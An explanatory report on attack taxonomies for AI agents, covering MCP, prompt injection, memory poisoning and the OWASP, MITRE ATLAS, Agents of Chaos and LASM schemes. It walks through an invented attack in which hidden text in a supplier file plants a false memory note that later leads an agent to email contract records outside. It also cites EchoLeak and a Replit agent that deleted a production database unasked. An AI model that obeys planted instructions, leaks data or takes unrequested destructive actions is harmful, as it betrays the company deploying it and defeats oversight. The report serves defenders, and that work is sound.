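# Attack taxonomies for AI agents, security maturity models and detection priorities

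## AI agents, attacks on them, and the terms of security work

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. Where a chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, an agent can open the mailbox, find the invoice, compare it with the contract and draft the payment. This creates a security risk because the agent reads material that outsiders write and then acts with the company's own access rights. To plan for attacks, defenders need an attack taxonomy, which is a set of classes with a rule for deciding which class an attack belongs to. They also need to judge their own readiness, and many organisations do this with a maturity model, a graded scale of how well an organisation carries out its security practices, with criteria for each level. Since no team can watch for everything, defenders also have to decide which attacks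 to detect first.

### What an agent is made of

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an AI agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. The scaffolding is ordinary program code that assembles the model's input text, reads its output, and runs whichever tool the output specifies.

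Several other parts surround that core. The agent's instructions come from the developer, in a standing text called the system prompt, and from the user who sets the task. Memory holds the conversation so far and intermediate results, and in many agents also a long-term store of notes that the scaffolding loads in later tasks. Retrieved documents are pages, emails or database entries that the system fetches because they look relevant. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search, a mail program or a payment system. Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that the tools use to log in to other systems, and they set the outer limit on what the agent can do there. Some systems also contain other agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a coordinating agent passes subtasks to specialised agents that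 share its short-term memory.

An agent's parts work in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) divides this loop into planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the stored state. It repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. Each pass can bring in new text, and any of that text can affect the agent's next action.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI agents a common format for connecting to tools, so developers don't need to write separate software for each pair of agent and tool. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and it has spread widely. The main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month when a new version was announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

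The three roles in MCP are host, client and server. The host is the application in which the agent runs. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server offers the tools and data of one source, such as a mailbox or a database. When the agent needs something, the client requests the server's list of tools, which includes each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server's result goes back to the model.

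Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another; the host keeps the full history and enforces the boundaries. This separation is useful, but results from all the servers can still land in the same model context. A sentence that arrives through the mail server can therefore lead the model to call the contract server, which receives what looks like any other call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) leaves the choice of tool to the model and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, so a company can run an agent over MCP with nobody approving anything.

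### Why prompt injection works

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool output, and the attacker may never use the system. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

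*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example involving a recruiting system. The developer writes a prompt asking the model to score whether a CV meets the job requirements, and the software appends each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The developer meant the CV as data, but the model may treat part of it as an instruction.

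Security engineers have seen this confusion before in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix. The scaffolding joins the system prompt, request, notes, documents and tool results into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Labels can mark where a document begins and ends, but they are also tokens in that sequence.

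Developers can still make injection less likely to succeed. They can mark outside content more clearly, train the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a document, or scan incoming text for known tricks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and thinks injection may never have a complete fix. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He concludes, as Dehghantanha does, that anyone who runs an agent must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. That rule is hard to fault, even if David C's forecast proves wrong.

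The harm such an instruction can do depends on the model's tools. If the model only writes answers, a successful injection produces a bad answer, and a person still has to act on it. If the model can send mail or run code, the injection can do harm through those tools. David C puts the upper bound at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. He treats the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable, so he thinks designers should focus on fixed limits outside the model.

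One such limit, which he credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that reads a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's rights. The rule is attractive, but it would severely restrict the many agents that exist to act on what outsiders send in.

### An invented example: the purchasing agent

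The following company and incident are invented. The company runs an agent in its purchasing department. The agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up contracts and payment records, keeps notes in a long-term memory, sends mail from its own account and prepares payments. A finance employee approves every payment before it leaves the company, but the agent sends emails without anyone's approval.

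The attack runs as follows.

1. An outsider tampers with a delivery schedule that a genuine supplier then emails to the company in good faith. The visible page is ordinary. The file also carries hidden instructions meant for an AI agent.
2. The agent opens the schedule as part of a routine task, and the hidden text enters the model's context together with the rest of the file.
3. The agent saves a false note in its memory. According to the note, a certain outside address belongs to an auditor who is entitled to see contract records.
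4. Three weeks later an employee asks the agent to prepare a round of contract renewals. The scaffolding loads the stored notes, the agent gathers contracts and payment records, and it emails them to the outside address.

The agent uses only tools and credentials that the company gave it. No one transfers money or cracks a password, and the records leave the company three weeks after the email that started the attack.

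The separate pieces have real counterparts. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation from the software security organisation OWASP, describes EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant presented, an email thread contains a message with hidden instructions, and when a user later asks for a summary, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments outside. The presentation also describes an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, in which planted text still influenced answers weeks later. In the example closest to purchasing, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to declare a supplier payment safe, and a finance employee approves the fraud. Sotiropoulos gives this last example as an illustration and doesn't name an incident behind it.

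### Threat, vulnerability, attack, control, risk

It helps to keep these five words distinct, because people use them loosely and even official glossaries vary. The most common definition in NIST's *threat* entry is any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation through an information system, by means such as unauthorised access or disclosure. The entry collects well over a dozen definitions from different NIST publications. Some add the potential for exploiting a vulnerability, and one defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is closer to what most practitioners mean by risk.

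A threat is something that could cause harm, such as an outsider who wants the purchasing company's contract records. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen. The purchasing agent has at least two: the model can take instructions from a supplier's file, and the agent can write to its own memory without any check. An attack, such as the four steps above, is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. The finance employee's approval is a control on payments but not on email. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's adverse impact and its likelihood, so the same vulnerability can pose a high risk in one company and a low one in another.

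Some threats involve no attacker. Sotiropoulos recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a maintenance task that nobody had requested and deleted a production database. Under NIST's wording, this was a threat that materialised but not an attack, so a taxonomy of attacks has no obvious place for it. NIST nonetheless lists such behaviour by uncompromised models among the new security risks of agents, along with injection, poisoned training data and deliberate backdoors. It separates these risks from flaws that agents share with all software, such as weak login mechanisms. Those flaws are still common. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 of them in 11 agent frameworks, and each flaw let an attacker run code on the machine.

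### Tactics and techniques

Most security teams describe what attackers do using the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public knowledge base that the US research organisation MITRE began in 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, the attacker's aim at that point, and a technique as the "how". For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, copying them from an operating system's storage is a technique, and copying them from one particular Windows process is a sub-technique. The most specific level is the procedure, the exact way a known attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique, with named software on a real victim's machine.

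In the purchasing case, the tactic is the attacker's goal of gaining influence that lasts beyond one conversation. The technique is planting a note in the agent's memory. The wording hidden in the delivery schedule is part of the procedure and will differ from one attacker to the next.

A technique can serve more than one tactic. Strom and colleagues give the example of scheduled tasks, which attackers use both to stay on a machine and to gain higher privileges there. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as unordered and notes that a single intrusion may not include them all. For company networks and cloud systems, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques as of October. That month's release also added techniques that involve AI. There are separate lists for attacks on AI systems and agents, and several use the same form.

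### Telemetry, rules and alerts

Telemetry is the recorded data, such as tool calls and network connections, in which an analyst could see an attack. For systems that contain a language model, David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Failed calls deserve attention too, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. MCP recently made part of this easier by putting the tool's name in the header of each web request, starting with the July version. According to Model Context Protocol, a gateway can use that header to route and meter calls without opening the message. The header will show that the agent sent an email, but not why it did so.

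A detection rule is a condition that software checks against telemetry. Some rules look for a signature, which AMU Edge's *Cybersecurity Terms and Definitions* describes as a distinctive pattern for matching against previously identified attacks. Others look for behaviour, such as a first email to an unknown address straight after a bulk look-up of contracts. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that ATT&CK has included detection logic for specific platforms, called "analytics", since its October 2025 release. Signatures of the text itself are a weak basis for detecting injection, for the same reason that phrase filters are.

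When a rule matches, the software can raise an alert, which is a notice for an analyst to investigate. An alert with no attack behind it is a false alarm. Recording an event and alerting on it are separate decisions, and Strom and colleagues explain the difference with ipconfig, a small Windows program that displays network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are in a network, but ordinary staff with a faulty connection run it far more often. A record of each use may be worth keeping for a later investigation, but an alert on each use would overwhelm the analysts.

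This problem is more acute for the purchasing agent, because every step of the attack is also part of its daily work of reading attachments, saving notes, looking up contracts and sending mail. After discovering the leak, the company has three questions to answer. What kind of attack was this, given that it began in a supplier's file, passed through the agent's memory and ended in an outgoing email? What should the company have had in place beforehand? What should it watch for first, given that its staff is limited and the agent's normal work involves the same actions as the attack?

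## How an attack taxonomy is built

The purchasing company first wants to know what kind of attack it suffered. One analyst might call it prompt injection, another memory poisoning, a third excessive permissions and a fourth a data leak. They would all be right, because each describes a different aspect of the incident. Prompt injection is the attacker's method, memory is what the attacker altered, excessive permissions are a weakness in the company's set-up, and the leak is the result. Whoever builds a taxonomy has to choose which of these aspects its classes will describe.

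### What a class can stand for

A class can stand for the cause of an attack, which is the weakness that allowed it, such as the purchasing agent's unchecked access to its own memory. It can also stand for a technique, such as hiding instructions in a file, or for an affected component, such as long-term memory. Some taxonomies instead sort attacks by the security property they violate, traditionally confidentiality, integrity or availability. The attack on the purchasing agent violated the confidentiality of the company's contracts. A class can also stand for a harm, such as a competitor learning what the company pays its suppliers.

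A list that mixes these units puts the same attack in several classes. Someone using it to count incidents might count the purchasing attack five times, and two analysts who had to pick one class could easily pick different ones.

Attack categories overlapped long before AI agents existed. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) reviewed the attack lists of their time and found that the categories in the simplest ones overlapped badly. One list of 24 terms included both "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that waits for some condition before doing damage), although a virus can contain a logic bomb. Another list had seven categories, which mixed techniques (stealing passwords), weaknesses (bugs) and results (denial of service). Sharper definitions would not have solved the problem, because attackers usually combine several methods and a real attack would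 still belong in several classes.

One remedy is to sort each attack several times, once for each unit. In *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (1997), Lindqvist and Jonsson classified intrusions by technique and by result, and introduced the concept of a "dimension" of classification. Howard and Longstaff divided an attack into five parts: the tool an attacker uses, the vulnerability it exploits, the action this allows, the target of that action and the unauthorised result. Each part has a short list of options, and classifying an attack means choosing from each list. The *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (2018) of the European Union's NIS Cooperation Group also separates the nature of an incident from its impact.

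Attack taxonomies for AI agents still mix different kinds of categories. Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate attackers' goals from entry points, preconditions, paths and persistence, which is sound. But their seven goals include data theft and fraud, which are ends, alongside persistence and supply-chain compromise, which are usually means. They address this by dividing the goals into "enablers" and "outcomes", but persistence is still both a goal and a separate dimension.

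### The tests of a taxonomy, and where they conflict

Howard and Longstaff give six tests for the classes of a good taxonomy:

- They are mutually exclusive, so an item that belongs in one class belongs in no other.
- They are exhaustive, so every item has a class.
- They are unambiguous, with definitions precise enough to leave no doubt about where an item goes.
- They are repeatable, so different people who classify the same item get the same result.
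- They are logical and intuitive enough for people to accept them.
- They are useful for learning something about the field.

The two authors expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of these tests, particularly when information about an attack is imprecise.

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) formally defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics. Every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so characteristics have to be mutually exclusive only within a dimension. The purchasing attack can therefore be "memory" in the dimension of affected component and "confidentiality" in the dimension of violated property. Dimensions also reduce the number of labels needed. Three dimensions with eight, five and four characteristics distinguish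 160 combinations with only 17 labels.

Their method has the designer ask who will use the taxonomy, and for what, before choosing any classes. The designer then derives a "meta-characteristic" from the answer, the general feature from which all the others must follow. Their example is computers, which a designer could sort by processing power for one kind of buyer and by how people interact with them for another. A team deciding where to place controls might sort attacks by component, while a team writing detection rules might sort them by when they become visible.

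The designer then works in rounds. In a bottom-up round, they take a sample of real objects, note what the objects have in common and group those features into dimensions. In a top-down round, they propose dimensions from theory and check whether real objects fit them. The process ends when a round meets conditions fixed in advance, for example that it added, merged or split nothing and that every characteristic has at least one object. Nickerson and colleagues wanted to replace guesswork. They judged that 24 of 73 papers proposing taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business relied on intuition. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) updated this guidance eight years later.

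A designer cannot satisfy all the tests at once. Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that conciseness can conflict with what they call robustness, which means having enough detail to tell objects apart. Detail also reduces repeatability. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, a scheme for incident-response teams, strongly advises organisations to exchange only main categories, because subcategories cause confusion. Adding an "other" class makes any list exhaustive, but analysts learn little from the items in it.

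Exclusivity, the rule that each attack belongs to only one class, causes the most trouble for attacks on agents. An attack that passes through a file, a memory store and a mail tool could reasonably go in three classes, and choosing only one loses accurate information about the attack. Trusted Introducer lets an incident have several classifications, but this makes statistics harder to read because the class totals no longer add up to the number of incidents. A third option is to keep one exclusive class for counting and record everything else separately.

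### "Agents of Chaos": one main class per attack

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) takes this third option and sorts attacks on AI agents by causal mechanism, the process through which an attacker's content or code gains control of the agent.

The researchers first searched Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv with seven families of queries, followed citations in both directions, and added material such as security advisories and incident reports, up to July 2026. They kept 98 of the 186 candidates they found. To qualify, a source had to concern an agent and contain enough technical detail to identify an attack path, a security effect or a safeguard. They excluded hallucinations, ordinary model errors and attacks that produce only bad text, so the case of the Replit agent that deleted a database without any attacker would be out of scope.

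Next they broke the sources down into what they call atomic attacks. A single paper may describe several attacks, and several papers may describe the same attack under different names. The coders treated two descriptions as separate attacks if the mechanism or the attack surface differed materially. They also separated them if the attack process changed because of a difference in the attacker's access, the delivery, the insertion point, the activation condition or an indispensable target. Differences in wording, victim model, objective or impact were not enough. Under these rules, malicious instructions in a web page and in an email can be one attack, because both exploit the same confusion of data and instructions. Two attacks in the same file are distinct if one depends on the model reading a sentence and the other on the machine running a program.

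The coders worked bottom-up by writing down the causal process of each attack, and top-down by grouping related processes into eight classes and reviewing the result for consistency. Nickerson and colleagues recommend a similar approach. Each atomic attack then received exactly one primary class, based on its decisive mechanism.

| Class | What decides membership | Atomic attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
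| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The model treats outside text as instructions | 57 | 38 |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | The attacker manipulates a tool or its interface, for example its description | 70 | 21 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | Corrupted memory or retrieved data is indispensable to the attack | 34 | 21 |
| Multi-agent attacks | Interaction between agents is central to the compromise | 18 | 12 |
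| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | A trigger activates behaviour that the attacker implanted earlier | 19 | 14 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | The attack exploits the way an agent runs code or operates a computer | 24 | 10 |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | Compromise through a reusable component is essential | 51 | 17 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | The attacker alters the choice of goals, the task state or the planning logic | 11 | 4 |

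The attacks add up to 284. The source counts add up to more than the 98 sources because one source can describe attacks of several classes. Tool attacks are the largest class by number of attacks, but prompt injection appears in the most sources. Neither ranking shows which attacks are common in practice. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that the figures describe what the literature contains and that several attacks can come from one paper.

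The coders used separate dimensions to record what the primary class leaves out: the target component, the attacker's access, the delivery channel, the insertion point, the activation condition, the abused capability, the attacker's objective, the downstream impact, and whether the attack persists or spreads. Three more fields cover the evidence. Several of these dimensions allow more than one value, unlike those in Nickerson and colleagues' definition, so only the primary class is strictly exclusive.

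The dimensions show patterns that the class names alone do not. Of the 57 injection attacks, 52 take effect when the agent processes the attacker's content. Of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, 31 take effect only when the agent later recalls or retrieves the poisoned material, so a test of a single exchange can miss them. Other patterns are less informative. All 19 backdoors activate on a trigger, but Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that the class requires one by definition.

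Working with single attacks also let them link safeguards to specific attacks instead of whole classes. They identified 452 safeguards and 660 pairs in which a source connects a safeguard with an attack. In 382 of those pairs, nobody had tested the safeguard against the attack. They rated protection as strong in 32 of the 278 tested pairs. A chart that marked a whole class as "covered" because it had one safeguard would hide these gaps.

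#### How far two coders agreed

Repeatability is the test of a taxonomy that readers can check with numbers. Two people coded the sources independently, and adjudication then settled their differences. Of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified, they gave 125 (78.62%) the same primary class. Some of that agreement could be luck, so the review also reports Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The result was 0.75, which is good for a choice among eight classes.

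The coders agreed much less on what counts as one attack. One had 280 records and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct records were common to both. The 78.62% therefore covers only attacks that both coders had identified. If every unmatched record counts as a disagreement, the coders agreed on both the attack and its class in about a third of all cases. That measure is harsh, because one coder may have split an attack that the other left whole. But the total of 284 depends on how attacks are split, so another team following the same rules could well get a different total.

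Disagreements between the coders were settled by returning to the source and applying fixed rules. One disputed record describes a backdoor that activates while the agent is using a tool. The first coder filed it under tool attacks because the malicious behaviour appears during tool use, and the second filed it under backdoors because nothing would happen without the implanted trigger. The final class was backdoor, because attacks are classified by the cause of the compromise rather than by where the effect appears.

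The eight classes don't follow the principle perfectly. "Computer-use and coding-agent attacks" is named after a kind of agent, and Truong-Le and colleagues describe supply chains as delivery channels, although delivery is supposed to be a separate dimension. The boundary rules reduce the overlap by requiring the component or route to be essential to the attack. Coders must still judge what "essential" means, which may explain part of the disagreement.

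### LASM: sorting by layer and by time

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) has a different purpose, which is to show system designers where a control belongs. Chu argues that names of attack types don't help with this. For example, "adversarial inputs" covers both a string of characters tuned to break a model's safety training and a poisoned document in a knowledge base, but the first is addressed in the model and the second in how memory is managed.

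Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) sorts attacks by the part of the system they target. Its seven layers are the foundation model, the agent's reasoning, its memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed components, and governance, which covers logging and accountability. A second axis sorts attacks into four classes by the time between planting the attack and the harm. In the first three, the harm comes within one call to the model, later in the same session, or in a later session through stored memory. The fourth covers attacks that aren't confined by session boundaries, such as slow drift in behaviour or a backdoor in the model's weights that a trigger activates. Together, the two axes make a grid of 28 cells.

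Chu placed 116 research papers from 2021 to April 2026 in this grid, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues count attacks. A paper could occupy several cells, so there were 144 assignments in total.

#### Are the layers disjoint?

Chu claims that no two layers share a trust boundary or a point of defence, and supports this with a theorem. If a defence raises alerts using only data from layer i, and an attack leaves that data exactly as it would otherwise be, then the probability of an alert is the same with and without the attack, so the defence has no power to detect it. The proof is sound and takes two lines, because the assumptions almost contain the conclusion.

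The theorem's practical importance depends on how many attacks meet its assumptions. In an agent, text that enters through a tool becomes part of the model's input, affects its reasoning, may end up in memory and can reappear in the next tool call. An attack carried by that text leaves traces on several layers, and a defence on any of them has at least a chance of working. Chu states that the theorem does not apply to attacks that span layers or to defences that read several of them.

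Other parts of the survey also suggest that the layers aren't strictly separate. In discussing a customer-support agent, Chu concludes that the attack surfaces of memory and tool execution are "not orthogonal". Five of the survey's 15 classes of defence appear on two layers each, and the coding places one well-known study of backdoored models on the foundation, reasoning and governance layers. The time axis isn't fully independent of the layers either. A dormant backdoor belongs to the fourth time class partly because it sits in the model's weights.

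Chu describes LASM as an analytical framework for locating controls, not a plan of physically separate units. The layers work well for that purpose, as a checklist of places where a designer should have a defence, but they are much less convincing as mutually exclusive classes of attack.

#### The 6.3% finding

The survey's best-known figure is that slow attacks on the upper layers account for 9 of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%. These assignments fall in the six cells, out of 28, that combine the coordination, ecosystem or governance layer with one of the two slowest time classes. Chu considers this an under-studied zone that contains the most severe threats.

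Only 38 of the 144 assignments fall on the three upper layers, and only 39 fall in the two slow classes. If layer and time were unrelated, we would expect 38 × 39 / 144, or about 10 assignments, to fall in both groups, and nine do. Researchers have written little about upper layers and little about slow attacks, but nothing in the grid suggests that they avoid the combination in particular.

The claim about severity has weaker support because the coding does not measure severity. Chu gives three examples of grave threats in the zone: covert collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misaligned behaviour by the agent. But in the survey's own table of defences, collusion falls in the two fast time classes and memory poisoning falls on the memory layer, both outside the zone.

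One person did all the coding, so nobody knows how repeatable it is. Chu tested the 6.3% figure by dropping papers and shifting assignments at random, and it stayed below 9%. These tests check for chance errors, but Chu concedes that they would not reveal a consistent bias in coding borderline papers.

Unlike a plain list, a grid has empty cells that can be informative. Chu finds seven cells for which the surveyed literature has no defence and reports documented attacks in three of them. The number with documented attacks seems to be higher, because the backdoor study mentioned above demonstrates an attack that Chu assigns to two more of the seven.

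### The purchasing-agent attack under both schemes

An analyst using Truong-Le and colleagues' rules to classify the purchasing-agent attack first has to decide whether it is one attack or two. It could be split into an injection that makes the agent write a false note and a poisoned note that makes the agent leak records. The two halves have different activation conditions, which can justify a split. But under the rules, an attack doesn't become two merely by passing through several stages, and the first half achieves nothing for the attacker without the second. One attack seems the better reading, though a careful analyst could disagree.

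Classified as a single attack, it belongs to memory and retrieval poisoning. That class applies when the attack depends on corrupted memory and the memory does more than deliver instructions. The note qualifies because it contains a false fact about an auditor and no command. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing when the agent reads the note three weeks later. The dimensions record the rest of the attack: delivery by email attachment, insertion through the agent's ability to write to memory, activation on recall, abuse of the mail tool, and disclosure of contract records as the impact.

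Under LASM, the attack spans two layers because the hidden text arrives as tool output and the note is stored in memory. Chu's rules would put a paper about such a chain on both. The time class is clear because the payload stays in memory across sessions.

Chu gives a very similar case, also as an illustration. A customer sends a support agent a PDF receipt that contains an instruction in microscopic text. The agent stores the instruction and six weeks later approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. In the logs, the first session looks like a routine ticket and the second like a routine refund. The purchasing company can learn from this to compare what the agent stored in one session with what it did in another. The label "prompt injection" would not have suggested that comparison.

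#### Does "decisive cause" have one answer?

The purchasing attack worked because the model followed the hidden text, the agent could store an unchecked note, and the agent could send mail without approval. If any of these conditions had been missing, the records would have stayed inside the company. We therefore can't identify a single cause by asking which condition was necessary, and the word "indispensable" in the rule for memory poisoning applies equally well to the injection.

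The ruling on the disputed backdoor helps rule out the mail tool, since nobody tampered with it and it was only where the harm occurred. That leaves injection and memory, and one way to choose between them is to imagine replacing each in turn. If a dishonest employee had typed the false note into memory, the leak three weeks later would have looked the same. If the hidden text had made the agent send the records at once, the harm would have followed within minutes and a single session's log would have contained all of it. Memory therefore makes the bigger difference to someone who has to detect the attack, but a researcher comparing how well different models resist hidden instructions would have good reason to file the case under injection.

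The facts of the attack don't settle which cause was decisive. The best defense of assigning it to a single class is that the class is a filing rule to prevent double counting, not a finding about causation. This defense is persuasive as long as people can apply the rule consistently and the other necessary conditions stay on record. Nickerson and colleagues similarly judge taxonomies in general by their usefulness rather than their truth.

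The second condition holds only partly for the purchasing case. The attack dimensions include the abused capability (sending email) but not the missing approval, since approval appears only in the separate catalogue of safeguards. A company that looked only at the class "memory poisoning" might spend its whole budget on the memory store, although a human check on outgoing email could also have stopped the leak.

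## The main taxonomies of attacks on AI agents

Security teams looking up the name of an attack are more likely to use a list from OWASP, MITRE, a government agency or a vendor than a research survey. These lists overlap a good deal but serve different purposes. OWASP's covers what can go wrong with an agent, MITRE's covers what an attacker does at each stage, and the Cloud Security Alliance designed its MAESTRO model to show which part of a system to examine. An entry in one list may therefore have several counterparts in another, or none.

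### OWASP's threat list and its Top 10

OWASP maintains two lists for agents. The longer one, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, dates from February 2025, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) describes it as a reference based on threat models. A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a particular system, given its parts, its data and the people who might attack it. Someone building one for the purchasing agent would check, for each threat on the list, whether the agent has the parts that the threat depends on.

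OWASP numbers the threats T1 to T17. Four concern the agent's information and goals: memory poisoning (T1), cascading hallucinations, in which one false output feeds later steps (T5), goal manipulation (T6), and misaligned or deceptive behaviour (T7). Five concern what the agent can do: tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), identity spoofing (T9) and unexpected code execution (T11). T8 covers actions that nobody can trace afterwards. Two involve the people who work with the agent, whom an attacker can flood with approval requests (T10) or manipulate through the agent's answers (T15). The remaining five concern other agents and suppliers: poisoned communication (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), abuse of the protocols between agents (T16) and supply-chain compromise (T17).

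The Top 10 for Agentic Applications condenses this and other OWASP guidance. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on it, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025). Its review board included people from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. The definitions and examples below follow the presentation by Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work.

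| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to achieve | A hidden message in an email thread turns a request for a summary into an order to send the thread outside |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool, within its permissions, to harmful effect | An attacker gets an agent to treat valid records as "old", delete them and email the data outside |
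| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent ends up with more authority than it should have, often through inherited credentials | A coding assistant's access token leaks to a lesser agent, and an attacker uses that agent to delete a code repository |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt, model or other agent loaded at run time is malicious or altered | Output from a manipulated GitHub tool suggests further steps, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials |
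| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input makes the agent write or run unsafe code | An agent called Auto-GPT obeys a web page, runs a script, and the script breaks out of its isolated environment |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or retrieved data steers later behaviour | Text planted in Gemini's long-term memory distorts answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent copies a real one's description, and other agents send it privileged instructions |
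| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows | A monitoring agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent's output looks reliable | A finance employee approves a fraudulent supplier payment that an assistant has declared safe |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | The Replit agent deletes a production database |

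A ranked list of risks, such as a top ten, includes only those that readers should worry about first, whereas a catalogue of techniques is meant to include every known technique, rare or common, at roughly the same level of detail. The entries in a ranked list can therefore be broad and of different kinds. ASI01 describes something an attacker does, ASI03 is largely a weakness in how companies hand out credentials, ASI08 is a consequence, and ASI10 can happen without an attacker.

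The order of the entries is not a reliable guide to their priority. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) presents its entries as a response to incidents and expert review, and gives no score that ranks ASI04 above ASI05. A company with a single agent that writes no code has little reason to prioritize ASI05 or ASI07 over ASI09.

One goal of the Top 10 was to map its entries to the longer list of threats, and OWASP released a matching version 1.1 of that list on the same day. If we match the two lists by name, most threats clearly correspond to a Top 10 entry. T6 corresponds to ASI01, T2 to ASI02, T3 and T9 to ASI03, T17 to ASI04, T11 to ASI05, T1 to ASI06, T12 and T16 to ASI07, T5 to ASI08, T10 and T15 to ASI09, and T7 and T13 to ASI10. Three threats have no entry of their own: resource overload, untraceable actions and human attacks on multi-agent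 systems. Resource overload does appear as "unbounded consumption" in OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications. A team that uses only the agent list could easily overlook resource overload and actions that leave no usable record.

The attack on the purchasing agent fits ASI06 best, because the false note in memory caused the leak. ASI01 also fits, since Sotiropoulos lists PDFs and emails among the places where attackers hide new goals, and so does ASI02, since the agent misused a mail tool it was authorized to use. The advice that comes with the entries is useful for defenders. Sotiropoulos recommends validating content before it enters memory, requiring approval for individual actions, and watching for new communication partners, any of which could have exposed or stopped the leak. The list is less helpful for reconstructing what happened, because it doesn't connect the three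 entries or put them in order.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. It contains tactics, techniques, mitigations for those techniques, and case studies that describe an incident or security exercise as a series of techniques. Most tactics have the same names as in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration. Others, such as AI Model Access, are specific to AI. MITRE's data file lists each tactic's identifier, description, and dates of creation and last change, with a link to the equivalent ATT&CK tactic if there is one.

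The size of ATLAS varies by release, so any count should name the version. In autumn 2025, MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for the November 2025 release. MITRE (2026) listed 16 tactics and 101 techniques as of late May. Secondary pages often give different counts because they describe different releases or because some count sub-techniques as techniques. Including sub-techniques raises the autumn 2025 count from 66 to 112.

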